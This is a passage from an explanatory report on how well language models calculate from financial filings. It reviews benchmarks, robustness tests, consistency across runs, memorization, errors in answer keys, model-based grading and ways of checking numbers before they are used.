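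Kang and colleagues also gave a small finance model, DianJin-R1-7B, extra training on about 57,000 financial examples. Its score on FinanceIQ, an existing finance test, rose from 62.3% to 77.9%. Its score on QuantEval's calculations rose only from 42.8% to 48.4%, even though the training set included 7,000 examples built to match QuantEval's format.

FinQA limits tables to 20 rows, so it does not test the problems that larger tables create. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) tests models on financial spreadsheets, with questions that range from simple lookups to complex reasoning. GPT-5.2 with reasoning averaged 80.4%. On one of the most complex files, which covers 152 companies and eight funds, it and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 55%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%.

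### Are common ratios enough?

A narrow test may be good enough if most real work consists of common ratios, or if strong models can handle the rest. The test's average is the right one for a team whose questions have the same mix as the test. If a model is equally accurate on every kind of question, the mix doesn't matter, because the average is the same for any mix.

There is little direct evidence for the first claim. The share of each operation in FinQA reflects what eleven people chose to ask about single pages, not what analysts ask their tools. A team could check this by sorting several months of its own questions by the operations they need. An equity analyst who mostly compares margins may find a mix close to FinQA's, but a lender who monitors covenants almost certainly won't.

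But rare questions can matter more than their share of the test. In the example with 95% accuracy on common operations and 40% on rare ones, rare operations make up under 6% of the FinQA-like test but account for 42% of the errors. Some of these errors, such as a wrong rate of return in an acquisition, could easily cost more than ten times as much as an ordinary one. If each cost exactly ten times as much, they would account for about 88% of the total cost of errors.

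The evidence on the second claim is mixed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on covenants support it, as do the small differences between easy and hard problems in FinanceReasoning. Tong and colleagues' results count against it, because leading models lost between about 12 and 20 points on single financial measures when they had to supply the formula themselves. The group then trained Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, on 6,301 worked solutions, which raised its accuracy without formulas from 47.9% to 56.5%. So at least part of the difficulty was a lack of practice with these measures. FinMathBench also suggests that familiarity matters, since it found that models do worse when they solve for a less usual quantity.

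These studies can't settle the question, because they use different models, documents and rules for marking answers. A better experiment would test one current model on one set of filings, with the same number of questions for each kind of calculation. The evidence should be about equally hard to find for each kind, and experts should check the answer key. The model should be able to run code, and should answer each question once with the formula and once without it. If accuracy stayed within a few percentage points across all kinds, even without the formulas, a test made up mostly of ratios would be a reasonable guide to accuracy on the others. If accuracy fell sharply on some kinds, the test would need enough questions on each of them to measure the drop.

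## What happens when the wording, the numbers or the run changes

Most of the scores so far come from asking each question in one wording about one version of a document. In practice, an analyst may phrase the question differently, upload a poor scan or ask again next week. A tool is robust if it still gives correct answers after such changes. Testers measure robustness with perturbations, which are controlled changes to a question or a document.

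### Two rules

The answer should stay the same when a change keeps the meaning, a property called invariance. If the change alters a figure used in the calculation, the answer should move by the amount the formula implies, which is called equivariance. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) reports that HELM, a broad evaluation of language models from 2023, tested both properties.

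The opening example shows how each kind of change should affect the answer. In that example, a company's revenue grew by 10%, from $1,500 million in 2024 to $1,650 million in 2025.

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "By what percentage did sales rise in 2025?" | 10% |
| Reordered rows | The revenue row moves to the bottom of the table | 10% |
| Irrelevant figure | A new sentence gives the number of employees | 10% |
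| Changed units | The table shows 1,500,000 and 1,650,000 "in thousands" | 10% |
| Altered value | 2025 revenue becomes $1,725 million | 15% |
| Missing evidence | The filing no longer gives 2024 revenue | Decline, and name the missing figure |

After changing a value, the tester has to check how much the answer changes. The extra $75 million is 5% of 2024 revenue, so growth should rise by five percentage points. A model that wrongly divides by the later year's revenue reports 9.1% before the change and 13.0% after it, a rise of only about four points.

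When a tester alters the values in a filing, the new answers are easy to mark because the tester can run the reference program on the new figures. Keeping the filing consistent is harder, because a real filing gives revenue in several places and uses it in other totals. If the tester changes only one of these figures, the filing contradicts itself, and the right response is to point out the contradiction instead of answering 15%.

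*V-FiLLM* (2026), a test of financial calculations on tables, avoids this difficulty by altering only cells that the reference calculation doesn't use, so the reference answer can't change. It empties some of these cells, overwrites others with values such as a trillion or the word "ERROR", and swaps in rows from other companies. But an analyst who found a trillion in the next row might reasonably stop and ask about it, so giving the usual answer without comment isn't always the best response.

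### Flawed questions and missing filings

Kamble and colleagues at the AI company Writer built a test called FailSafeQA around the mistakes users make. It has 220 questions about 10-Ks, which the group shortened to at most 25,000 tokens. A language model wrote the questions and helped produce three altered versions of each: one with spelling errors, one in the clipped style of a search engine query and one in lay terms. A fourth version kept the original question but added to the filing the kind of errors that scanning software makes. In the last two versions, the model being tested received no filing in one and an unrelated filing in the other, so it should have declined to answer.

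The group tested 24 models and used another language model to grade the answers. The robustness score is the share of questions on which a model gave an acceptable answer to the original and to all four altered versions.

| Model | Original question | All five versions | Declined, unrelated filing | Declined, no filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96% | 89% | 50% | 27% |
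| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 96% | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| Phi-3-mini | 86% | 58% | 54% | 34% |

GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in each version, but only 85% correctly in all five, because it failed on different questions in different versions. Across the models, lay wording and scanning errors lowered scores the most.

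Every model was better at answering questions than at declining the ones it couldn't answer. The most robust one, o3-mini, made something up in 41% of the cases where it didn't have the right filing. In a calculation, an invented input would make the result wrong without any warning. Software can detect a failed upload before the question reaches the model, but Kamble and colleagues point out that it can't detect an unrelated filing, so the user has to know something about the document.

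Across all 24 models, the scores for answering robustly and for declining when necessary have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. Qwen2.5-32B did well on both, and Phi-3-mini did badly on both. The group nonetheless describes a trade-off between the two, because some of the most robust models were poor at declining. A single model might still face a trade-off, for example if an instruction to decline more often made it refuse questions it could have answered, but comparing different models can't show whether it does.

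The group ranked the models by combining the two scores, with more weight on declining to answer. Writer's own model, Palmyra-Fin, came first with 0.81, ahead of Qwen2.5-32B with 0.80. With equal weights, Qwen would be narrowly ahead on the published scores. A finance team should therefore choose its own weights, based on whether a missing answer or an invented one would do it more harm.

Some of the drop in scores from lay wording may also come from flaws in the test. In one published pair, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" is reworded as "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" Many people would take the second question to be about profit, so a model that explains the rise in profit has arguably answered the question it was asked, even though the original question was about revenue.

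FailSafeQA involves little calculation, because a short quotation from the filing had to be enough to support each answer. The models tested also date from early 2025 or earlier.

### School problems with new numbers

Researchers have mostly used school mathematics to study how well models calculate when the numbers change. In 2024, a group at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 word problems into templates and fills each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Because it changes the numbers, it tests the second rule as well as the first.

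*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) used 1,000 of these variants to test whether writing code makes a model more robust. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, solved each variant and its original in three ways: in words, with one program, and with a program it wrote and ran step by step.

| Method | Original | Changed | Drop | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
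| Chain-of-thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 points | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 points | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 points | 25 | 11 |

The drops for chain-of-thought and the single program differ by 0.4 percentage points. The study's statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.096), though Kutakh sees a trend against code. The test also treats the problems as independent, although each template supplied about ten of them. In one template, about corn and cannoli, both code methods failed on 9 of 11 variants and chain-of-thought on 2. Without that template, the single program would probably have had the smaller drop. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer either chain-of-thought or code.

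The evidence that accuracy fell at all is stronger. With chain-of-thought, 18 problems went from right to wrong and only 5 went from wrong to right. If the problems were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time. They aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

Part of any drop in accuracy may also be due to harder arithmetic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran GSM-Symbolic on 20 open models and accounted for questions sharing templates. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. They found that the variants had larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of the eight.

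Haiku failed every version of one problem whose answer key is wrong. The problem asks what it costs to fill a 111-foot flower bed with plants that are a foot wide and 1.5 feet apart. The key gives $342, which implies 74 plants, but 74 plants would need more than 180 feet. The correct cost is $168. Kutakh attributes the failures to a basic misunderstanding by the model, but Haiku's usual answer of about $162 was much closer to the correct cost than the key's.

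All of these are school math problems with a few small numbers in a short paragraph. Solving them doesn't require searching a filing or knowing accounting. A drop of one or two points on them suggests that a cheap model can usually repeat a simple calculation with new numbers, but we can't use it to predict the drop on a 10-K.

Other researchers have measured much larger drops. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested six models on 1,121 school problems from another set and on 6,701 versions of them in which only the numbers had changed.

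| Model | In words: original | In words: altered | With code: original | With code: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 72.5% | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3% | 72.6% | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.0% | 73.8% | 96.8% | 77.0% |

Code reduced the drop for all three, but it remained large. On harder problems from the MATH collection, code didn't help GPT-OSS-120B, which lost 29.4 points with code and 28.2 when working in words.

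The altered problems themselves partly explain why these models lost 13 to 25 points when Haiku lost less than two. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the altered school problems and 17% of the altered MATH problems have wrong reference answers, although they say that removing these made only a modest difference. They also limited the length of responses, which may have cut some solutions short.

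Rounding mattered more, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. If a problem asks for the minimum number of books, the answer has to be a whole number. In a separate run with code, Llama's accuracy fell by 14.4 points on the altered problems, and automatic rounding recovered about half of that. The original numbers may have divided evenly, so the model didn't have to decide how to round. Altered values in a filing can cause a similar problem. For example, if a tester changes last year's small profit to a loss, the model can no longer use the ordinary growth formula.

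Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct programs. The number of problems it solved in the original version but got wrong in at least one altered version fell from 431 to about 212, but the drop in accuracy barely changed, from 14.4 to 13.7 points. The model had become more consistent, partly by failing all versions of the same problem, which Zhou and colleagues call "consistency without correctness". A finance tool that always divides by the later year's revenue has the same fault. It satisfies the first rule because it answers 9.1% however the analyst phrases the question, but that answer is wrong every time.

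### Figures that may or may not matter

Filings contain many numbers that a given calculation doesn't need. In the original GSM-Symbolic study, adding one irrelevant clause to each problem cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that adding sentences without numbers did little harm at first, but adding sentences with numbers lowered accuracy by up to 51.55%.

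*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests that many of these "irrelevant" clauses could reasonably be read as relevant. It repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause irrelevant in only 117 of them. One rejected clause gave last month's price for an item alongside the current price.

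On all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the subset of 117, it fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from chance. That subset is too small to rule out a modest drop, but large enough to rule out one of 30 points.

The same ambiguity is common in company accounts. Suppose a filing adds that 2025 revenue includes $60 million from a business acquired in July. Reported growth is still 10%, but an analyst who wants growth without acquisitions would subtract the $60 million and get 6%. If the question doesn't specify which growth rate to calculate, 6% is a defensible answer, though the model should explain it. Someone who knows accounting therefore has to check each added figure before the test counts a changed answer as an error.

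### Remembering instead of calculating

A model may also get an answer right because its training data included the company's figures. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses the dates of FinQA's reports to test how scores vary over time. All the reports are older than today's models, whose training data may include both the filings and FinQA's published answers.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested GPT-4o's recall of economic figures by asking for them by name and date, without giving it any document. Its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months before its training data ended in October 2023, and 0.26 points for later months.

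Telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 had little effect. When asked whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%, it was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time. Removing names didn't reliably hide a company either. GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the right quarter, from an earnings call with the names, dates and numbers removed.

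These results matter most for forecasts. Look-ahead bias occurs when a model "predicts" an event that its training data already covered. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show mathematically that a tester then can't tell skill from memory by looking at the model's answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of how much a forecast's apparent success depends on memorization.

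Extracting a reported number is usually safer because the right answer doesn't depend on what happened later, and the same should be true of calculating growth from two reported figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that memorized facts can still contaminate such tasks, but they don't show that GPT-4o calculates badly. A model could remember every figure in a filing and still calculate correctly.

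In *Caution Ahead* (2025), Bradford Levy argues that language models are extremely poor at numerical reasoning and that look-ahead bias may explain much of their apparent success in finance. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Levy altered companies' financial statements and found that the accuracy of the models' predictions fell to chance. Levy suspected that the models had been relying on memory.

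Predicting a company's future is a different task from calculating a ratio, because no formula gives the right answer. *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024) reported that GPT-4, given anonymous statements, predicted the direction of earnings better than analysts did. If a model does no better than chance once the statements are altered, its earlier predictions may have relied on recognizing the company from its figures and remembering what came next. But the alterations may also have removed real patterns that a skilled forecaster would use. The result is therefore consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't show whether the model could calculate growth from the altered figures.

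Levy's criticism of numerical reasoning is more relevant to calculation but partly out of date. The paper first appeared in December 2024 and tested GPT-4o. GPT-5 was nearly always right on *FinVeriQA*'s short calculations, even without code.

A tester can directly check whether a calculation tool relies on memory by altering the values in a filing. Suppose a real company's revenue grew by 10%, and the tester changes the filing so that the correct answer is 15%. A model that still answers 10% may be using remembered figures. The new value should not be extreme, because FinMathBench found that models sometimes "correct" extreme values, and a tester could mistake that for memory.

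### Asking the same question again

A language model can give a different answer when the same prompt is run again. It generates words one at a time, with some randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, it should always produce the most likely word.

Single-run accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right when it answers each one once. A stricter measure counts only the questions that it gets right on every one of k runs. If pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i on any one run, and the runs are independent, the expected scores are

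```
single-run accuracy  = average of pᵢ
right on all k runs  = average of pᵢᵏ
```

Two tools can each score 90% on a single run but differ in consistency. One might always get the same 90% of questions right, while the other has a 90% chance of getting each question right on each run. Over five runs, the first would be right every time on 90% of the questions, and the second on only about 59%.

However, the second tool's errors are easier to fix. If it answers five times and returns the most common answer, its accuracy rises to about 99%. The first tool stays at 90%, because its errors are the same every time. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested behaved more like the first tool. Taking the most common of ten answers raised their accuracy on the altered school problems by less than two percentage points.

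These two tools can't be distinguished by their average scores. On a test of 1,000 questions, the second tool would score between 88% and 92% on nearly every run. Kang and colleagues ran QuantEval three times on three models and found that average scores on the knowledge and calculation questions varied by less than half a point. This suggests that their ranking of models is reliable, but not that the models gave the same answer to each question every time.

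In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) of IBM tested whether individual answers changed between runs. They asked five models questions about the 10-Ks of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, with 16 runs under each set of conditions, and counted two answers as identical only if every character matched. At a temperature of zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3-8B, gave identical answers every time. The rate of identical answers was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B, 56% for Mistral-Medium and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

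Such variation occurs partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the numerical results inside the model. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different responses to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero.

They conclude that the small models are suitable for all regulated tasks and that GPT-OSS-120B isn't compliant. Their results don't justify this, because they measured whether a model's answers matched each other, not whether the answers were right. "10%" and "10.0%" count as different answers, and a model that always returns 9.1% gets a perfect score even if 9.1% is wrong. Sixteen runs is also a small sample, since even 16 identical answers are compatible with a true match rate of about 81%.

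The researchers also propose a check that compares the numbers in two answers and ignores differences of up to 5%. This tolerance is too loose for inputs to a growth rate. If 2024 revenue was $1,500 million and a model extracts 2025 revenue as $1,650 million in one run and $1,732 million in another, the two figures pass the check, but the growth rate changes from 10% to 15.5%.

Structured output was more stable than prose. At a slightly higher temperature of 0.2, the models wrote the same database queries each time, but only 25% to 75% of their answers about 10-Ks were identical. Short calculation programs may also vary less than written explanations, though the study didn't test such programs.

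In a longer analysis, a model has more choices that it could make differently from run to run. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) had models repeat the same data analysis ten times and found that results could differ even at a temperature of zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that the models had prepared the data in different ways. With a filing, a model might use closing inventory in one run and average inventory in the next.

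Different choices can also change the conclusion. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents had to decide whether simulated data showed that investment returns were predictable. Three leading models each analyzed the same datasets three times, and each reached the same conclusion all three times for 70% to 85% of the datasets. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did so for 45% of the datasets with unpredictable returns and 15% of those with slightly predictable returns.

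This variation complicates every comparison between an original question and an altered one. If a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, the cause may be the alteration or the variation between runs. Kutakh's study ran each version once, at a temperature of zero, on the assumption that the results would be reproducible. Running the unchanged questions several times would show how many of the 18 problems that went from right to wrong might have done so without any alteration.

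## How far scores and answer keys can be trusted

A score depends on both the model and how the tester marks its answers. The marking rule may be too loose or too strict, and the answer key may be wrong.

### The right answer from the wrong program

Execution accuracy depends only on the number a program returns. Suppose the company in the opening example, whose revenue rose from $1,500 million to $1,650 million, also made an operating profit of $165 million in 2025. A model asked for revenue growth divides 165 by 1,650. That gives the operating margin, but the margin and revenue growth are both 10%, so the answer counts as right.

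Coincidences like this are rare when the answer could be any number, but common when it is yes or no. Khatuya and colleagues report that FINDER answered all 20 yes-or-no questions in FinQA's test set correctly, but random guessing would get about ten right.

Program accuracy guards against lucky answers. Chen and colleagues replace the figures in the model's program and the reference program with symbols, then check whether the two are mathematically equivalent. Their example, with simpler symbols, is this pair of programs:

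| Step | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| #0 | add(a, b) | add(d, c) |
| #1 | add(c, d) | add(a, b) |
| Answer | subtract(#0, #1) | subtract(#1, #0) |

Both programs compute (a + b) − (c + d). The second adds the two pairs in the opposite order, so it swaps #0 and #1 in the last step. The check accepts the second program, but would reject the profit margin as an answer to the growth question.

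The check applies the rules of algebra but not those of accounting. Suppose a balance sheet shows liabilities of $900 million, equity of $600 million and total assets of $1,500 million, and the question is what share of the assets the liabilities finance. The reference program divides 900 by 1,500. The model's program adds 900 and 600, then divides 900 by the result. Both get 60%, and both are valid because assets always equal liabilities plus equity. But the check rejects the model's program because a/b and a/(a + c) are not algebraically equivalent.

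If the answer key is right and nobody disputes the format of the answers, a system's real accuracy lies between its program score and its answer score. The best 2021 system scored 58.86% on programs and 61.24% on answers, while the human experts scored 87.49% and 91.16%. Experts seldom get a right answer by luck, so their wider gap probably comes mostly from valid programs that differ from the reference.

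Many newer systems report only execution accuracy because they write Python instead of FinQA's notation. For this reason, Khatuya and colleagues couldn't submit FINDER's programs to the ConvFinQA test set, so they used its development set.

### One answer, two marks

Suppose revenue fell from $1,470 million to $1,290 million, a change of −12.245%. The lenient rule in the table below combines two rules that Tang and colleagues found in older tests, one that allowed an error of 1% and another that ignored units and signs. They adopted the strict rule for FinanceReasoning.

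| Answer | Lenient: within 1%, any sign or unit | Strict: within 0.2%, sign and unit must match |
|---|---|---|
| −12.24% | Right | Right |
| −12.2% | Right | Wrong |
| 12.24% | Right | Wrong |
| −0.1224 | Right | Wrong |

If the correct answer is −12.24%, most analysts would accept −12.2%, which is correct to one decimal place, but object to 12.24%, which turns a fall into a rise. A strict scoring rule treats both as equally wrong, so it is fair only if the question specifies the answer format. Tang and colleagues therefore specified units, signs and decimal places. They also reworded ambiguous questions, such as one asking for "the range of" a set of values, which could mean either 70.18–81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

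A loose tolerance can also hide a wrong formula. If revenue grows by a rate g, a model that divides by the later year's revenue gets

```
(later − earlier) / later = g / (1 + g)
```

which is too low by a fraction g/(1 + g). When growth is 10%, the model's answer is 9.1% too low and fails under any of these rules. When growth is 4%, the model returns 3.85%, which is only 3.8% too low. A test with a 5% tolerance would accept this mistake for any growth rate up to about 5.3%, which includes many ordinary companies. A 1% tolerance would accept it only up to about 1%.

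### Mistakes in the answer key

FinanceReasoning (Tang et al.) revised 15.6% of the 1,330 questions it took from four public datasets, correcting 95 answers and clarifying 113 questions. In CodeFinQA, the version of FinQA with Python solutions, it corrected 55 of 795 answers, or 6.9%.

Scores on CodeFinQA then rose sharply, even though the marking had become stricter. DeepSeek-V3 went from 61.8% to 85.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 60.9% to 87.4%. The group corrected or clarified only 14.2% of the questions, so those changes can explain at most about 14 points of the 24-to-27-point rise. The rest probably came from telling the models which unit and format to use. If so, many of the answers previously marked wrong differed from the key only in unit or format.

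The changes also affected comparisons between models. DeepSeek-R1 moved from just behind DeepSeek-V3 to just ahead of it on CodeFinQA, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On FinanceMath, where the group revised 30% of the questions, R1's lead over V3 grew from 12.5 points to 24.

Tang and colleagues revised 494 (82%) of the 600 re-checked questions in FinMMDocR, the test on page images, before releasing it. The 82% reflects corrections to annotations drafted by two language models, not errors in the published key. Of the revisions, 451 concerned which pages held the evidence. Only 80 questions needed a change to the solution, and 36 needed a change to the wording. The 80 changed solutions suggest that a key written by those models, with no human check, would have had a faulty solution for about 13% of the questions. The group had also discarded another 159 questions.

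Spörer looked for mistakes in the answer key by reviewing model answers that an automatic judge had marked wrong. The review led to corrections of 67 incomplete reference answers and 15 that contained claims the source didn't support. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can only raise the models' scores. If a model's answer contains the same mistake as the key, the judge marks it right and nobody reviews it.

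Khatuya and colleagues attributed 7 of the 100 FINDER errors they reviewed to the answer key or the question. FINDER got 24.68% of FinQA wrong, so such faults lowered its score by about 0.07 × 24.68 = 1.7 points. This is much less than the 6.9% of answers that Tang and colleagues corrected in CodeFinQA, perhaps partly because Khatuya and colleagues counted some differences in format, such as −24 against 24, as FINDER's errors. FINDER also learned from FinQA's training questions, so it may sometimes have made the same mistakes as the key.

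Errors in the answer key matter most when models do well. If 7% of the reference answers are wrong and a model never matches a wrong one, its score is 93% of its real accuracy.

| Real accuracy | Score | Share of apparent errors that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.8% | 10% |
| 90% | 83.7% | 39% |
| 97% | 90.2% | 69% |

If 7% of the answers in a key were wrong, a perfect model would score only 93%. For a model that scores around 90%, more than two-thirds of the apparent errors would be right answers. Experts scored 91.16% on FinQA, which may be close to the highest score its key allows. A two-point gap between leading models could then reflect how often each happens to match the key's wrong answers.

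### FinChain: marking every step

A tester can avoid some of these problems by having a program write both the question and the answer key. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) contains 290 templates on 58 financial topics. Each template is a short program that picks random numbers, puts them into a question and computes every step of the solution. One produces questions such as how much interest $5,000 earns in two years at 4%, compounded quarterly. The first step calculates the final balance, $5,414.28, and the second subtracts the deposit to get $414.28. The numbers are new each time, so a model can't have memorized the answer.

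Templates can contain mistakes too, and a faulty one repeats its mistake in every question it produces. Finance experts found problems in 29 of the 290 templates, mostly in units, rounding or clarity, and corrected them. But one published template still rounds the interest rate per period to four decimal places before compounding. At 5% a year, compounded monthly, this rounding raises seven years' interest on the initial deposit from 41.8% to 42.2% of that deposit. A model that calculates exactly would give an answer almost 1% below the answer key. That answer would pass under FinChain's tolerance of 5% but fail under a tolerance of 0.2%.

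The group's main score, ChainEval, is mostly about the steps:

```
ChainEval = 0.9 × step alignment + 0.1 × final answer
```

A step earns credit only if its result is within 5% of the matching reference step's result. The amount of credit depends on how similar the two steps' descriptions are. Xie and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,900 questions, then examined six models' answers to a sample of 200. The table shows five of those six models.

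| Model | ChainEval | Right final answer | No error found (sample) | Calculation error (sample) | Conceptual error (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.2 | 84.2% | 70.5% | 18.0% | 8.5% |
| Mathstral | 59.9 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 36.0% | 30.5% |
| Fin-R1 | 58.1 | 52.8% | 39.0% | 35.5% | 18.0% |
| Finance-Qwen | 34.6 | 31.6% | 10.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |

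GPT-5-mini had the highest ChainEval score, and GPT-4.1 had the most correct final answers, at 84.7%. Besides calculation errors, the models got signs or units wrong, invented facts and produced unreadable output. About a third of Finance-Qwen's answers contained invented facts or were unreadable. The models wrote out their calculations in text, so running code would probably have prevented many of the calculation errors.

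Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, gave the right final answer more than twice as often as it gave a solution without errors. For GPT-5-mini, the two rates were almost the same. The sample may have been harder than the full test, but the size of Mathstral's gap suggests that weaker models often reach an acceptable number through faulty steps.

In one of GPT-5-mini's conceptual errors, the task was apparently to raise a holding of $47,408 to 80% of a $60,427 portfolio. The model calculated that this would take $4,668. That is correct if the investor adds new money, but rebalancing moves money within the portfolio and requires only about $934.

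Even this analysis contains a marking mistake. Its published example of a calculation error is GPT-5-mini's multiplication of 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632, which gave $6,693,751.51. Xie and colleagues call this incorrect and give the right total as about $6.68 million, but the multiplication is correct to the cent. An earlier step may have produced a slightly wrong factor, but the total is only about 0.2% too high.

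Some low scores may also be due to the test conditions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.0% of the final answers right, although it did well on FinanceReasoning. It reasons at length, and the test limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so many of its solutions probably stopped before the end.

### Do step checks penalize valid alternatives?

ChainEval compares steps in order, though it tolerates extra or missing steps to some extent, and Xie and colleagues say that a solution doesn't have to match the template strictly. If the reference solution calculates sums of 30 and then 20, followed by their difference of 10, a model that calculates the 20 first can't get full credit for both sums. If a matching step earns one point and any other pair earns none, this solution gets at most 55 out of 100. FinQA's equivalence check would give it full marks. The liabilities example would also lose credit, because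 the reference has no step that adds liabilities and equity.

ChainEval also does not reproduce expert judgment very closely. Finance experts rated the reasoning in 100 answers, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.655 with ChainEval's scores, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.434 for ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. But in that sample, the experts' ratings of the final answers predicted their ratings of the reasoning better than ChainEval did, with a correlation above 0.94.

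Step scores are therefore more useful for finding where a solution went wrong than for ranking tools. To tell a lucky answer from a valid alternative method, a tester can rerun the model's program with different figures. If operating profit changes from $165 million to $180 million, the program that divides profit by revenue returns 10.9%, although revenue still grew by 10%. The program that adds liabilities and equity remains correct for any consistent balance sheet.

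### Language models as judges

Software can compare a single number with an answer key, but an explanation of why one company's margin fell faster than another's has to be read and judged. Many tests use a language model for this. In *FINLFQA*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers about pairs of quarterly reports, then compared its grades with those of finance-trained annotators on 50 examples. The correlation was 0.807 for numerical correctness but only 0.630 for whether the reports supported the answer's claims. So GPT-4o was less reliable at spotting unsupported claims, which are also harder for a busy reader to check.

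A high correlation with experts' grades doesn't show that a judge's grades are neither too high nor too low. A judge that gave every answer exactly one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. In FrontierFinance, for example, the AI grader gave much higher scores than the human graders. In FinLFQA, GPT-4o also graded its own answers, which received the highest score of the eight models, 13.7 out of 15, but contained only 58.0% of the numbers in the reference answers.

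Even that count of matching numbers was lenient. Long and colleagues accepted differences of 1% and also treated numbers as equal if they differed by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million. The second rule avoids penalizing a model for writing "3,000 thousand" instead of "3 million", but it could accept growth of 0.1% when the correct answer is 10%, or $1,650 thousand when it is $1,650 million.

*SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on harder cases, using 62 questions about SEC filings on which automatic judges had disagreed. Financial experts graded two models' answers to each question. GPT-4o rated each answer wrong, partly correct or fully correct, repeated this five times, and gave the same grade every time in 85.5% of cases. Its five grades combined matched the experts' grade 75% of the time. The experts agreed with 90.5% of its combined "fully correct"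 grades, but it gave a lower grade to a fifth of the answers they considered fully correct.

Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary questions, but Ben Yoash and colleagues chose the rule for combining the grades using the same answers, which inflates the measured agreement. Agreement also depended on the judge, falling to 51.5% with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which missed more than half of the fully correct answers.

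### When a rerun gives a different score

In the rerun mentioned earlier, Khatuya and colleagues used program-of-thought with GPT-4 and scored 69.38% on FinQA, where the method's inventors had reported 74%. The difference is about 53 of the 1,147 test questions, which is probably too large to be due to chance alone. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 in the meantime, or the two groups may have used different prompts or marking rules. Nobody can compare the answers one by one, because the inventors published the FinQA test responses from the other models they tested but not from GPT-4.

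Khatuya and colleagues also use the rerun as the baseline when they report that FINDER improves on program-of-thought by 8.56%. This is a relative gain, so it looks larger than the difference in scores, which is about six percentage points. Their headline improvement of 5.98% over APOLLO is also relative, and the score rises by only 4.25 points.

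## Catching wrong numbers before they are used

An analyst can't tell from a test score, even a trustworthy one, whether a particular growth rate is right, so a person or software has to check it. The table lists seven checks, each with an error it would catch and one it would miss. Most of the errors come from the earlier example, in which a company's revenue grew by 10%, from $1,500 million to $1,650 million, while one division's revenue grew by 20%.

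| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity (assets equal liabilities plus equity) | The tool reads liabilities of $900 million as $90 million | The tool takes all three totals from last year's column |
| Recomputation by a second method | Growth of 9.1%, from dividing by the later year's revenue | Growth of 20%, from the division's revenue |
| Unit and range check | Growth of 109,900%, from mixing billions with millions | Growth of 9.1% |
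| Tracing each input to its cell | A revenue figure that appears nowhere in the filing | Growth of 9.1%, because both inputs are genuine |
| Agreement between models | A slip that only one model makes | A misreading that both models share |
| Declining to answer | A guess at 2024 revenue when the filing doesn't give it | A division's revenue that the model takes for the company's |
| Human review | Adjusted profit in place of the GAAP figure the analyst wanted | A plausible number that gives the reviewer no reason to look closer |

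### Following the 9.1% error

Suppose a range check accepts any growth rate between −50% and 100%. It would stop a wrong answer of 109,900% but not a wrong answer of 9.1%, which any sensible range would include. A narrower range would also stop more correct answers, especially for companies whose results really are extreme.

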